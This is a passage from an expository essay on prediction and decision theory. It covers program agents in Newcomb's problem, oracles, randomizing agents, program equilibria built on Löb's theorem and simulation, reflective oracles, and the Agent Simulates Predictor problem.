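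The commenter's claim that agents must be less than general computers is true of every physical agent, because physical agents have finite memory. Even so, an agent's choice is easy to predict only if the agent chooses reasonably soon.

### A predictor with an oracle

The other way out of the dilemma is to give the predictor more power than any ordinary computer has, such as an oracle that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs. The predictor asks the oracle whether the submitted program will ever choose. If so, the predictor runs the program to see what it chooses. If not, it predicts that the program will never choose. These predictions are correct for every ordinary program, including Detour, and require no deadline.

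This works only if the agents cannot consult the oracle. If they can, an author can write a contrarian that repeats everything the predictor does, including its questions to the oracle, and then does the opposite of what the predictor forecast. The predictor gets this agent wrong even though the oracle makes no mistakes, because the oracle only answers questions about programs that don't consult it.

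One could give the predictor a stronger oracle, which answers halting questions about programs that use the original oracle. The predictor would then be right about all of those programs, but it would fail again once agents could consult the stronger oracle too. The same problem recurs with each stronger oracle. Like extra computing time, an oracle helps the predictor because the agents lack it. Newcomb's problem doesn't need an oracle, since a deadline makes every ordinary program predictable.

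### Inputs that arrive after the reading

So far, the predictor has known the agent's whole input. If some of the input arrives after the predictor has read the code, even a perfect simulation may give the wrong forecast. For example, a program could take one box if the room's thermometer shows an even number and both boxes if it shows an odd number, and the predictor would have to guess the temperature.

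In the comments on Aaronson's post, a reader objected that no such predictor could exist, because a copy of the agent in a different environment would receive different information. Aaronson accepted this as defensible, but preferred to imagine a predictor that also simulates the environment, which can take much more computation. Another reader pointed out that an agent might ask a few friends for advice, in which case the predictor has to predict the friends too.

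Suppose a program asks three friends and follows the majority. Each friend independently recommends one box with probability 0.7. The chance that all three do so is 0.343, and the chance that exactly two do is 3 × 0.49 × 0.3 = 0.441. The program therefore takes one box with probability 0.784. A predictor that knows the code and these probabilities, but can't examine the friends, does best by forecasting "one box" and is right 78.4 percent of the time.

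The organisers can avoid the problem by putting the agent in a sealed room and fixing its input in advance. Alternatively, the predictor can run the program on every input that might arrive, which takes about a million runs if 20 bits are unknown. If the program takes one box every time, the missing information doesn't matter. No shortcut works for all programs, because whether a program gives the same output on every input is another question that Röger lists as undecidable.

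### Agents that toss a coin

A random bit is an input that nobody can know in advance. Consider a program that takes one box with probability p, using a truly random coin. Suppose the predictor forecasts "one box" with probability q. Its forecast is independent of the coin, so its accuracy is

q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p).

This accuracy is linear in q, so it is highest at q = 0 or q = 1. The best accuracy is therefore the larger of p and 1 − p, however much computing power the predictor has. The predictor achieves it by always forecasting the more likely choice, which makes it right 70 percent of the time when p is 0.7 and 50 percent of the time when the coin is fair.

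At p = 0.7, the predictor always forecasts "one box" for this agent, so the coin's result is no evidence about what is in the box. The predictor is right every time the coin selects one box and wrong every time it selects both. Its overall accuracy is 70 percent, which is above the 50.05 percent threshold for Newcomb's problem. That isn't enough here, because the accuracies for the two choices must add up to more than 1.001, and they are 1 and 0. The contents can still depend on p, so the programmer's choice of p may be a Newcomb problem even though the program's choice isn't.

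Nozick's rule leaves the opaque box empty if the agent randomizes. It covers an agent who tosses a coin and also one who decides by whether the next object he sees is blue, an input that arrives after the prediction. A randomizing agent gets nothing when it takes one box and $1,000 when it takes both, so if it takes one box with probability p, it expects 1,000 × (1 − p) dollars. With a fair coin that is $500, less than the $1,000 it would get by always taking both boxes.

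To apply the rule, the predictor has to recognize a randomizer. It can easily check whether the code contains an instruction to toss a coin, but a program might toss a coin and take one box however it lands, in which case its choice isn't random. Rice's theorem applies here too, so no predictor can always tell whether the tosses affect the choice. If the program has a deadline, the predictor can run it on every possible sequence of tosses, but 20 tosses already give about a million sequences.

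Aaronson's rule, under which the box holds the million with the agent's own probability p of one-boxing, avoids this difficulty. The agent's expected payoff is

1,000,000p² + 1,001,000p(1 − p) + 1,000(1 − p)².

The terms stand for one-boxing with a full box, two-boxing with a full box, and two-boxing with an empty box. The p² terms cancel, leaving 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p). This expected payoff rises from $1,000 at p = 0 to $1,000,000 at p = 1. An author who accepts the calculation will therefore again submit a program that always takes one box. A program that flips a fair coin has an expected payoff of $500,500 under this rule.

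The predictor can fill the box with probability p without calculating p. It runs one copy of the program with fresh random bits and fills the box if the copy takes one box. At p = 0.7, this is less accurate than always forecasting "one box", which would be right 70 percent of the time, because the copy and the agent agree with probability only 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58.

In a version of the problem by the philosopher Leslie (1991), the predictor succeeds even when the agent tries to choose randomly. The narrator has faced the boxes 20,000 times, often choosing as randomly as he could at the last moment, and every time he has found a message from "Professor Laplace", who had predicted his choice. Luck can't plausibly explain this. If only 100 of the choices had been fair coin tosses, the chance of guessing them all would be about one in 10³⁰. The narrator should conclude that his choices were not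 random in the relevant sense, and that Laplace had information from which they followed. A predictor could do the same with many programs, which get their "random" numbers from a formula and a starting value. If it knows both, it can calculate every number in advance.

### Can repetition make a weak predictor strong?

Some participants in forum debates deny that a predictor that is right 50.05 percent of the time is really easier to build than a perfect one. They argue that anyone with an accuracy above one half can repeat the prediction many times and take the majority verdict, which will be right almost every time. They conclude that a slightly accurate predictor of arbitrary programs would give us a nearly perfect one, which they say Rice's theorem rules out.

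Taking the majority of repeated runs does work if the predictor's errors come from its own independent coin tosses. Suppose each run has a 60 percent chance of being right about this particular agent. The majority of three runs is right with probability 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, and the majority of 101 runs is right about 98 percent of the time. A predictor that is right only 50.05 percent of the time on each run can still reach 99 percent, but it needs about 5.4 million runs.

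Repeating the prediction doesn't improve accuracy if the predictor is always wrong about the same agents. A predictor that forecast "one box" for every reader of *Scientific American* would still be right about 71 percent of them after a thousand repetitions. Accuracy averaged over many agents is different from accuracy on each agent, and only the second can grow through repetition.

Most predictors probably fall between these cases. Suppose a predictor has a 70 percent chance of being right about each of 80 agents and a 20 percent chance of being right about each of another 20. Its average accuracy is 60 percent. With enough repetition, it becomes almost certain to be right about the 80 agents and almost certain to be wrong about the 20, so its accuracy rises and levels off at 80 percent.

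Repeated simulation also can't reveal how the agent's own random choice will turn out. If the program takes one box with probability 0.7, running thousands of copies will give the predictor an excellent estimate of that probability, but it can still predict the agent's choice with at most 70 percent accuracy.

The argument also shows that a predictor that tosses coins can't always answer and have a better than even chance of being right about every deterministic program. If it could, a deterministic predictor could work through all the sequences of coin tosses the first might get and give the forecast that came up more often. This second predictor would be right about every deterministic program, which is impossible.

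But Newcomb's problem only requires an accuracy above one half on the agents that the predictor actually meets. Suppose that 90 percent of the programs it meets choose within a million steps, that the rest choose later, and that one-boxers are as quick as two-boxers. A predictor that runs each program for a million steps and tosses a coin for the unfinished ones will be right about all of the quick programs and half of the slow ones, so its accuracy is 95 percent for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. To do better, it has to run the slow programs for longer or reason about their code.

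## Two programs that predict each other

In Newcomb's problem, only one party has to make a prediction. Game theorists have also studied what happens when both do. Two authors each submit a program, and each program receives the other's source code. The programs then play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each of them either cooperates or defects, and the authors collect the payoffs. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses these payoffs, with the first program's payoff first in each pair:

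| | Second program cooperates | Second program defects |
|---|---|---|
| First program cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First program defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a program 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other program does, and the other program's cooperation earns it 3 more. These payoffs have the structure of Newcomb's problem, with 1 in place of the $1,000 and 3 in place of the $1,000,000. Suppose the second program cooperates if and only if it predicts that the first will cooperate, and its predictions have accuracy R. The first program's expected payoff is then 3R if it cooperates and 1 + 3(1 − R) if it defects, so evidential decision theory recommends cooperating when R exceeds 2/3. If the accuracies for cooperators and defectors differ, the theory recommends cooperating when they add up to more than 4/3.

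The two programmers are in an easier position than the agent in Newcomb's problem. Each program reads the other's code after both are submitted, so a programmer's choice of program causally affects what the other program does. Even a causal decision theorist can therefore have good reason to submit a program that cooperates.

### When each program runs the other

The obvious way to predict a program is to run it. A program called Mirror, for example, runs the other program and copies its action. Mirror cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. But if both authors submit Mirror, the first Mirror runs the second, which runs a copy of the first, which runs a copy of the second, and so on, and no copy ever returns an answer. If the rules set a deadline and count a late program as defecting, both programs miss the deadline and each author gets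 1.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) quotes the economist Ken Binmore, who described this difficulty in 1987. Binmore imagined players that are Turing machines and exchange complete descriptions of their designs before the game. A general computer can then work out what the other machine will do, but he wrote that it cannot "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game". He concluded that perfect rationality is in this sense an unattainable ideal.

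A program can still do well in the prisoner's dilemma if it doesn't try to predict every opponent perfectly. Several approaches work, and they differ in which opponents the program can handle.

### Comparing texts

A program can avoid the regress by comparing the other program's text with its own, cooperating if they are identical and defecting otherwise. It needs its own text for the comparison, but a programmer can write a program, known as a quine, that reproduces its own text. R. Preston McAfee described this strategy in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988.

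If both authors submit this program, each gets 3. If one submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the author who switched gets at most 1. Neither author can gain by switching alone, so the two programs form what Moshe Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium in 2004.

Tennenholtz also proved that many other outcomes are possible. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates his theorem, which applies to any game whose rules exclude programs that never finish. A set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions. The players must be able to produce those payoffs by acting independently, and each player must get at least the amount the others could hold him to. In the prisoner's dilemma above, that amount is 1.

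The theorem allows some very unequal bargains. Suppose the first program always cooperates and the second cooperates half the time. The first author expects 1.5 and the second expects 3.5. Each program can check the other's text and defect if it isn't what was agreed. The first author would then get at most 1 by submitting a different program, so he has no reason to deviate. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

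Comparing texts only identifies exact copies. If two people have the same idea but choose different variable names, their programs will defect against each other. A program could ignore names and spacing, but it would still miss a version written differently. Calculate and Compare, the two programs that one-box at the same values of R, would fail such a test even though they have the same strategy. Rice's theorem implies that no program can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they have the same strategy.

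### Proving that the other program will cooperate

A program called Prover looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Mihaly Barasz and colleagues published this program in 2014 as FairBot, after unpublished work by Vladimir Slepnev. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Peano arithmetic can also express facts about programs, because a number can encode a program's text.

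Two Provers cooperate with each other, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. This result is not obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to leave them waiting for each other like the two Mirrors.

Let P be any sentence of arithmetic, and let Prov(P) be the sentence that P has a proof. Löb's theorem is that if arithmetic proves "if Prov(P), then P", it also proves P.

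Löb's theorem implies that arithmetic can prove "if P has a proof, then P" only for sentences P that it can prove anyway. This may be surprising, since the statement means only that a proof of P can be trusted. If arithmetic could prove "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1", for example, it could prove the false sentence 0 = 1. A proof that 0 = 1 has no proof would establish that conditional, so a consistent arithmetic cannot contain one, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

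The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Assume that arithmetic proves "if Prov(P), then P".

1. Construct a sentence L that is provably equivalent to "if L has a proof, then P".
2. Suppose that L has a proof. Arithmetic then proves "if L has a proof, then P". It can also check the proof of L, so it proves that L has a proof. Putting these together, it proves P.
3. By the assumption, if P has a proof then P is true. So if L has a proof, P is true.
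4. The conclusion of step 3 is equivalent to L, so steps 1 to 3 amount to a proof of L. Since L has a proof, P follows.

Let A and B be two Provers, whose source code may differ. Let a be the sentence "A cooperates with B" and b the sentence "B cooperates with A". Let P be the sentence "a and b".

1. A's code makes it cooperate if b has a proof, and B's code makes it cooperate if a has a proof. Arithmetic can prove both facts by following the code.
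2. Suppose that P has a proof. Then a and b also have proofs, since each follows from P.
3. By step 1, A and B both cooperate, so P is true.
4. Arithmetic has now proved "if Prov(P), then P". By Löb's theorem, it proves P.

There are therefore proofs that A cooperates and that B cooperates. Each Prover finds the proof it is looking for and cooperates, so each author gets 3. Neither author could get more by submitting a different program. To get 4, an author's program would have to defect while the other author's Prover cooperated, and a Prover cooperates only when it has proved that the other program will cooperate.

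The same argument doesn't show that the Provers defect. A Prover defects only if there is no proof that the other program cooperates, and arithmetic can't prove of any sentence that it has no proof. An inconsistent arithmetic would prove every sentence, so proving that even one sentence has no proof would show that arithmetic is consistent, and arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

### Proofs of limited length

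A Prover that finds no proof would search forever, since no program can decide for every sentence whether it has a proof. Andrew Critch dealt with this in 2019 by limiting the search. His version, here called Prover(k), checks all proofs of up to k characters and defects if none works.

This requires a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) states it as follows. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be an increasing computable function that grows at least as fast as some multiple of log k. Suppose the proof system can prove that, for every k above some number k₁, p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Then the system can prove p(k) for every k above some number k₂.

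To apply the theorem, let p(k) be "two copies of Prover(k) cooperate with each other", and let f(k) = k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, the programs find it and cooperate, so the condition holds. The theorem then gives a single proof covering every k above k₂. Applying that proof to a particular k means writing k down, which takes only 13 digits even when k is a trillion. For large enough k, the whole proof therefore fits within k characters, and both programs find it and cooperate. At k = 10 no useful proof fits, so both programs defect.

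Prover(k) always finishes, but it can take an impractical amount of time. If it searches in alphabetical order using an alphabet of 30 symbols, it may have to try more than 10¹⁴⁷ strings of 100 characters. Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem holds for any search order. If both programs try the right proof first, they will cooperate within a fraction of a second. In 2022 it was still an open problem whether two such programs could run on an ordinary computer with existing proof software.

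As a predictor, Prover(k) never mistakes a defector for a cooperator, provided that its proof system proves only truths. However, it may defect against a program that would have cooperated, because the proof is too long or the code is too tangled to analyse. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a large neural network, about which it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything useful.

### Outcomes that are hard to foresee

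Even people who can read both programs often guess wrong about what they will do. Over several talks, Critch and colleagues presented two Prover(k) programs to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members. After discussing them in small groups for about five minutes, around 95 percent guessed that the programs would find no proof and defect.

Suppose a program cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that the other program will defect. When k is large, two copies of this program defect against each other, even though it seems more generous than Prover(k) because it cooperates by default and never defects against a cooperator. To see why they defect, let p(k) be "the two copies defect". If p(k) has a short enough proof, both copies will find it and defect, so the theorem applies as before. Each copy gets 1, whereas two copies of Prover(k) get 3 each.

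Critch and colleagues suspected that when the cautious program meets the generous one, the cautious program defects and the generous one cooperates, but they couldn't prove it. The programs' near symmetry suggests that one will cooperate and the other defect, but the symmetry isn't exact because the proof-checker treats the words "cooperate" and "defect" the same way in both programs. Settling the question would require working out which program's search runs out and whether the other program can prove that it does.

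Prover also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn it 4 instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to exploit such opponents. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. The second proof must assume that arithmetic is consistent, because without that assumption PrudentBot can't prove that a Prover ever defects. Critch and colleagues listed as an open problem whether a version of PrudentBot with a limited proof search exists.

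### Simulation that stops at random

The two Mirrors never finish because every copy runs another before acting. Caspar Oesterheld suggested a simple remedy in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018). His program cooperates immediately with some small probability, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its action. Let this probability be 0.05, and call the program Stopper.

When two Stoppers play each other, each has a 5 percent chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise it runs a copy of the other, which also has a 5 percent chance of cooperating at once, and so on. Let E be the expected number of programs in this chain, including the original. The original always runs, and with probability 0.95 it starts another chain of the same kind, so E = 1 + 0.95E and E = 20. The two players' chains therefore contain 40 programs on average. A chain has more than 100 programs only about 0.6 percent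 of the time, and the probability that it never ends is zero.

The last program in the chain cooperates. The program that ran it copies this action, as does the program before that, all the way back to the original. Both players therefore cooperate with probability 1, even though the length of each chain is unpredictable. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. In a Stopper's chain, the last simulation corresponds to the first round.

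A program that always defects can exploit Stopper only 5 percent of the time. Its expected payoff is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15, compared with 3 for a program that cooperates. Defecting occasionally doesn't help either. If a program defects with probability d, Stopper defects against it with probability 0.95d, and the program's expected payoff is 3 − 1.85d, which is highest when d = 0.

The stopping probability can be as high as 2/3 before defection becomes the better option. At 2/3, the predictor is always right about cooperators and is right about defectors with probability 1/3, so its accuracies add up to 4/3, the threshold calculated earlier. At a stopping probability of 0.05, they add up to 1.95.

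Stopper doesn't depend on how its opponent is written, so two programmers can word their programs differently and choose different stopping probabilities. Only one of the programs needs to stop at random. If Stopper is paired with Mirror, Stopper's random stops will eventually end the chain, and both programs will cooperate.

Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that Stopper and Prover also cooperate with each other, although Stopper runs code and Prover proves theorems about it. Prover cooperates if there is a proof that Stopper will. Stopper either cooperates at once or copies Prover's action, so it cooperates if Prover does. So if there is a proof that Stopper cooperates, then Stopper does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so Prover cooperates and Stopper copies it. Stopper sometimes cooperates even with a program that always defects, so PrudentBot cooperates with Stopper only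 if its requirement is relaxed slightly, to accept a proof that Stopper defects against such a program with probability 0.95.

### What simulation can't achieve

Stopper doesn't extend easily to three players. Suppose that each program stops with probability 0.05 and otherwise runs both of the others. Each program then starts 1.9 more on average, so the number of simulations tends to grow. Let F be the probability that the whole process ends. It ends if the program stops immediately or if both of its simulations end, so F = 0.05 + 0.95F². The correct solution here is the smaller one, F = 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3 percent.

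Cooper and colleagues solved this problem by having each program first draw a random number of simulated rounds. The program then runs the others with altered random inputs, so that they draw smaller numbers than it did. The smallest possible number allows no further simulation, so every branch ends. The programs must also store and reuse their results, because otherwise they may repeat the same simulations so often that the expected running time is infinite.

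A single simulation may also fail to reveal an opponent that cheats only occasionally. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a trust game in which player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2. If she sends it, the money doubles to $6, and player 2 can keep it all or return $4. Suppose that player 1's program simulates player 2's program once and sends the money if the simulation returns $4. Player 2's author can then profit from a program that keeps everything a quarter of the time. The program receives the money with probability 0.75 and keeps $3 of it on average, so its author expects $2.25, compared with $2 from a program that always returns $4.

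Player 1 can prevent this by running the program twice and sending the money only if both simulations return $4. The cheating program then receives the money with probability 0.5625, and its author expects about $1.69. If the program keeps everything with probability d, its author expects 2 − 6d² + 4d³ dollars, which is never more than the $2 expected without cheating.

With three or more players, the outcomes that simulation can support also depend on whether the programs can see the same random numbers. Cooper and colleagues show that if they can, simulation supports essentially every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem. If each program has only its own random numbers, simulation cannot support some of these outcomes.

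Their example involves three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. Up to two pirates can instead defect and take 14 each, leaving the others with nothing. A pirate may also hire a lawyer. Two lawyers can enforce a fair split, which leaves each pirate with 9 after costs. A single lawyer can't stop a defector, so the other two pirates can deter one only if they both hire lawyers.

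Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4. The other two programs simulate it separately, so both predict defection and hire lawyers with probability 9/16, and the first pirate then gets 9. In the remaining 7/16 of cases, he gets 14 if he defects and 10 if he cooperates, or 13 on average. His expected payoff is 9 × 9/16 + 13 × 7/16 = 10.75, more than the 10 he would get by always cooperating. Defecting in response instead of hiring lawyers wouldn't help the others, because he would still expect about 10.66.

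Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared random numbers, no programs that use each other's code only by running it can keep all three pirates cooperating, provided that the programs don't respond to a deviation by running forever. Programs that compare texts can keep them cooperating, because if one program's text changes, both of the others detect it.

### Reflective oracles

In the prisoner's dilemma, two programs can predict each other because both benefit from being predictable. Matching pennies is a harder case. Two players, Matcher and Switcher, each show heads or tails. Matcher wins a dollar if the coins match, and Switcher wins a dollar if they differ.

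If both players are deterministic programs, they can't both predict correctly and play their best responses. Matcher would have to show the same side as Switcher, while Switcher would have to show the opposite side, so they are in the same position as a predictor and a contrarian agent.

Game theorists normally solve matching pennies by letting the players randomize. The only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own, is for both to show heads with probability 0.5. But this doesn't explain how a program that tries to predict its opponent would end up choosing at random. An oracle for the halting problem doesn't help, because it can't answer questions about programs that use the same oracle.

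Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano designed what they call a reflective oracle. It answers questions of the form "Does program M return 1 with probability greater than p?", where M may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. They prove that at least one such oracle exists.

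Random answers make the oracle immune to the diagonal argument. A program can query the oracle about whether the program itself will return 1 with probability greater than 0.5, and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. Any definite answer would be false, as it was for the agent that takes one box only when the announced probability of one-boxing is 0.5 or less. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and at that value the rules allow the oracle to answer randomly.

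Matching pennies works similarly. Matcher checks whether Switcher will show heads with probability greater than 0.5, and shows heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. Switcher checks the same thing about Matcher and does the reverse. Let m and s be the probabilities that Matcher and Switcher show heads. If s were above 0.5, Matcher would always show heads, so Switcher would always show tails and s would be 0. If s were below 0.5, Matcher would always show tails, so Switcher would always show heads and s would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so s must be 0.5. This is possible only if Switcher gets random answers, which requires m to be 0.5 too.

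Both players therefore choose each act with equal probability, as game theory recommends. Their randomness comes from the oracle, not from an instruction in either program to toss a coin. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in every game with finitely many players and actions, players who each use a reflective oracle to choose the act with the best expected effects will play a Nash equilibrium.

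In this sense the players perfectly predict each other's probabilities. Matcher correctly predicts that Switcher will show heads half the time, and still wins only half the games. The players also follow causal decision theory, so they defect in a prisoner's dilemma, because defecting always earns 1 more. An oracle that predicts the other player doesn't make a program cooperate unless the program is written to respond to cooperation. For example, a program could cooperate with probability 0.05 + 0.95x, where x is the probability that the other program cooperates. If two copies of it meet, x = 0.05 + 0.95x, so x = 1 and both cooperate without running each other.

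### Learning to predict from past play

Programs that cannot read each other's code may still learn from experience if they play the same game many times. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who start with beliefs about the others' strategies, update them by the rules of probability after every round, and always make the best choice given those beliefs. They showed that such players will learn to predict one another, and their play will come close to a Nash equilibrium, if each player's initial beliefs give some positive probability to what the others actually do. They called this condition a "grain of truth".

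The condition is easy to satisfy if the players consider only a few strategies. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player might consider only strategies that cooperate until a chosen round and then defect forever, or defect forever as soon as the opponent defects, if that happens earlier. If a player believes that his opponent uses one of these strategies, one of them is also a best response, so each player's beliefs can include the strategy the other actually uses.

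The condition is much harder to satisfy for a large class of strategies, because the class must also contain the best response to uncertainty over all its members. Otherwise the players will be wrong about each other. If a player considers every computable strategy possible, his best response may be uncomputable, and an opponent who considers only computable strategies will have ruled it out.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) solve this problem with reflective oracles. They define a class containing every strategy that a program can compute using one particular reflective oracle. The class includes all ordinary computable strategies and the best responses for a player who is uncertain which strategies in the class the others are using. If the players know the rules of a repeated game and start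 with suitable beliefs over this class, they learn to play something close to a Nash equilibrium.

Wyeth and colleagues extend the result to players who don't know the rules and may not know that other players exist. These players need to explore more than a purely rational player would, because a player who thinks exploring is too dangerous may never discover that he is wrong. So each player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts on it for a while before picking again. As the game goes on, the probability that each player's strategy is close to the best response to the others approaches 1.

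No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle, but some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce estimates that get arbitrarily close to the right answer, although it can't tell when they are close. A bigger problem is that all the players must use the same oracle. Two reflective oracles can give different answers where the rules allow more than one, and the players' predictions depend on those answers. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this assumption is hard to justify for humans, and tentatively suggest that it might suit members of a common culture.

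Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2001 that rational players can fail to learn to predict each other. Their players repeatedly play a game such as matching pennies, see each other's past moves, and always make the best choice given their beliefs. Each player's payoffs include a small random amount, drawn from a continuous range before play begins, and neither player knows the other's exact payoffs. As Wyeth and colleagues summarize the theorem, for almost every draw the players do not learn to predict each other and do not approach a Nash equilibrium.

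To see why, suppose Matcher's payoffs are $1.02 for matching on heads and $1 for matching on tails, and he cares only about the current round. If he thinks Switcher will show heads with probability h, heads is worth 1.02h to him and tails is worth 1 − h. He is willing to randomize only if these are exactly equal, at h = 1/2.02, or about 0.495. After any number of rounds there are only finitely many possible records of past play, so his way of learning can give only finitely many values of h. If a payoff is drawn at random from a continuous range, almost certainly none of those values will make heads and tails worth exactly the same. Matcher and Switcher therefore almost never randomize.

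If Switcher had learned to predict Matcher's moves, she would show the opposite side every time, but if Matcher had also learned to predict hers, he would change his move to match. They can't both predict each other correctly and respond in the best way, so at least one of them must keep making bad predictions.

The theorem doesn't contradict the result of Wyeth and colleagues, because their players have computable payoffs. Only countably many numbers are computable, so a draw from a continuous range almost never produces one. The shared oracle also adjusts the players' beliefs so that heads and tails have exactly equal value, which lets the players randomize.

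Foster and Young's players fail to predict each other, even though their moves are almost never random, because they have only the record of past moves. If Switcher could read Matcher's code and had enough time to run it, she could predict his every move and win every round, as long as he couldn't do the same to her.

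## An agent that can simulate its predictor

Being able to run the other side's code helps Switcher in matching pennies, but it can cost an agent $999,000 in a version of Newcomb's problem usually called Agent Simulates Predictor. Gary Drescher described this version, and Vladimir Slepnev posted it on LessWrong in May 2011 as *Example decision theory problem*. The predictor can do only limited computation, while the agent knows the predictor's program and has time to run it to the end.

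Consider an agent called Lookahead, which works as follows:

1. Run the predictor on Lookahead's own code to find out what it forecast.
2. Work out what each choice is worth, given that forecast.
3. Make the choice that is worth more.

If the forecast is "one box", Lookahead can get $1,000,000 by taking one box or $1,001,000 by taking both. If the forecast is "two boxes", it can get nothing by taking one box or $1,000 by taking both. It takes both boxes in either case. The predictor is too slow to run Lookahead, but it can work out that choice by reading the three steps, so it forecasts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty. Lookahead computes that forecast, takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

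The program Always gets $1,000,000 from the same predictor. Lookahead does worse, even though its calculations are correct. It isn't a contrarian, because it does what the predictor forecasts. It does worse because running the predictor reveals what is in the boxes, as if they were transparent, and Lookahead then takes all the money in them.

Once the agent has computed the forecast, R no longer applies, so evidential decision theory recommends the same choice as causal decision theory. If the forecast was "two boxes", the probability of finding the million is 0 whatever the agent does, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more on either theory.

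The predictor responds to the agent's code, and would have forecast "one box" if it had read Always. This counts against an objection from some participants in the forum debates. They say that a forecast the agent can treat as settled might as well be a rock with "two boxes" painted on it, and that nobody should expect to do well against such a rock.

### Trusting the predictor and computing its forecast

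*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* presents a formal version, crediting Slepnev with the model. The agent looks for proofs of statements such as "if I take both boxes, I get $1,001,000". It tries the possible payoffs from highest to lowest ($1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0) and makes the first choice it finds a proof for. If it finds no proof, it takes both boxes. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do, and fills the opaque box only if it proves that the agent will take one box.

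One side uses the axioms of Peano arithmetic, and the other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that every theorem of Peano arithmetic is true.

In the version where the agent loses, the predictor searches ZFC proofs up to a length N, and the agent can search all the proofs in arithmetic. (It needs an oracle to learn that such an endless search has failed.)

1. The predictor's search is finite, so arithmetic can trace it step by step and prove what the forecast is.
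2. If the forecast is "one box", arithmetic proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. The agent looks for such a proof first, so it takes both.
3. If the forecast is "two boxes", arithmetic proves that taking both yields $1,000. The agent finds no proof of anything better, so it takes both.
4. ZFC can prove all of this briefly. The predictor finds the proof and leaves the box empty.

The result changes if the agent and the predictor swap abilities, so that the agent searches ZFC proofs up to length N and the predictor searches all proofs in arithmetic. The agent can't trace the predictor's search, but it can prove that the predictor will be right. The agent's run is finite, so arithmetic can prove what it does, and ZFC proves that arithmetic won't prove anything false. It follows that taking one box yields $1,000,000. The agent can't find a proof that taking both yields $1,001,000,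 because it would act on that proof, the predictor would foresee this and leave the box empty, and ZFC would have proved something false. So the agent takes one box, and the predictor fills it.

The winning agent knows that the forecast is correct without knowing what it is. The losing agent knows what the forecast is, but can't even prove from its own axioms that the predictor's axioms are consistent. A commenter on the post says one could argue that the losing agent is right to take both boxes, but still finds it worrying that the agent proves that one-boxing yields nothing and fails to prove that it yields $1,000,000.

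### When a longer search loses the million

An agent can also lose the million by searching longer when its running time matters. Suppose the predictor runs the agent for N = 10¹⁴⁹ steps and treats any agent that hasn't finished as a two-boxer. The agent writes proofs in a 30-symbol alphabet, and checking one string counts as one step.

There are about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ strings of up to 100 characters. An agent can search them all for a proof that some choice yields $1,001,000, search them again for a proof that some choice yields $1,000,000, and still finish in time. If it raises the limit to 101 characters, each search covers about 1.6 × 10¹⁴⁹ strings and it misses the deadline. So if the proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 fits into 100 characters, an agent with the 100-character limit can get that amount, while an agent with the 101-character limit gets at most $1,000.

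An agent could search without a limit by checking strings in order of length and acting on the first proof that one-boxing yields the million. If that proof has 80 characters, the agent needs about 1.5 × 10¹¹⁸ steps. The agent has to keep track of its running time, because the proof must show that the agent will finish before the deadline.

This method fails if N is a random number of about the same size. A proof about the predictor has to include N. "10^149" is only six characters long, but a random 150-digit number needs about 100 characters even in the most compact notation, and the rest of the proof adds more. Checking every string of that length takes more than N steps. The agent Always avoids this problem because it takes one box without proving anything.

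### Choosing a strategy without using the forecast

The usual remedy is for the agent to choose a strategy before it computes the forecast, or at least without using it. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in the post that introduced the agent S, takes this approach. *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?* explains that other programs may inspect S's source code and try to simulate it, but the decision-maker controls what that code is. Choosing the code therefore also determines what the predictor will read.

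Suppose again that the predictor searches for a proof that the agent takes one box, up to some limit, and fills the box only if it finds one. An agent that computes the forecast can respond to it in four ways:

| If the forecast is "one box" | If the forecast is "two boxes" | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | Takes one box | $1,000,000 |
| Takes both | Takes both | $1,000 |
| Takes one box | Takes both | $1,000,000 if the predictor's limit is high enough, otherwise $1,000 |
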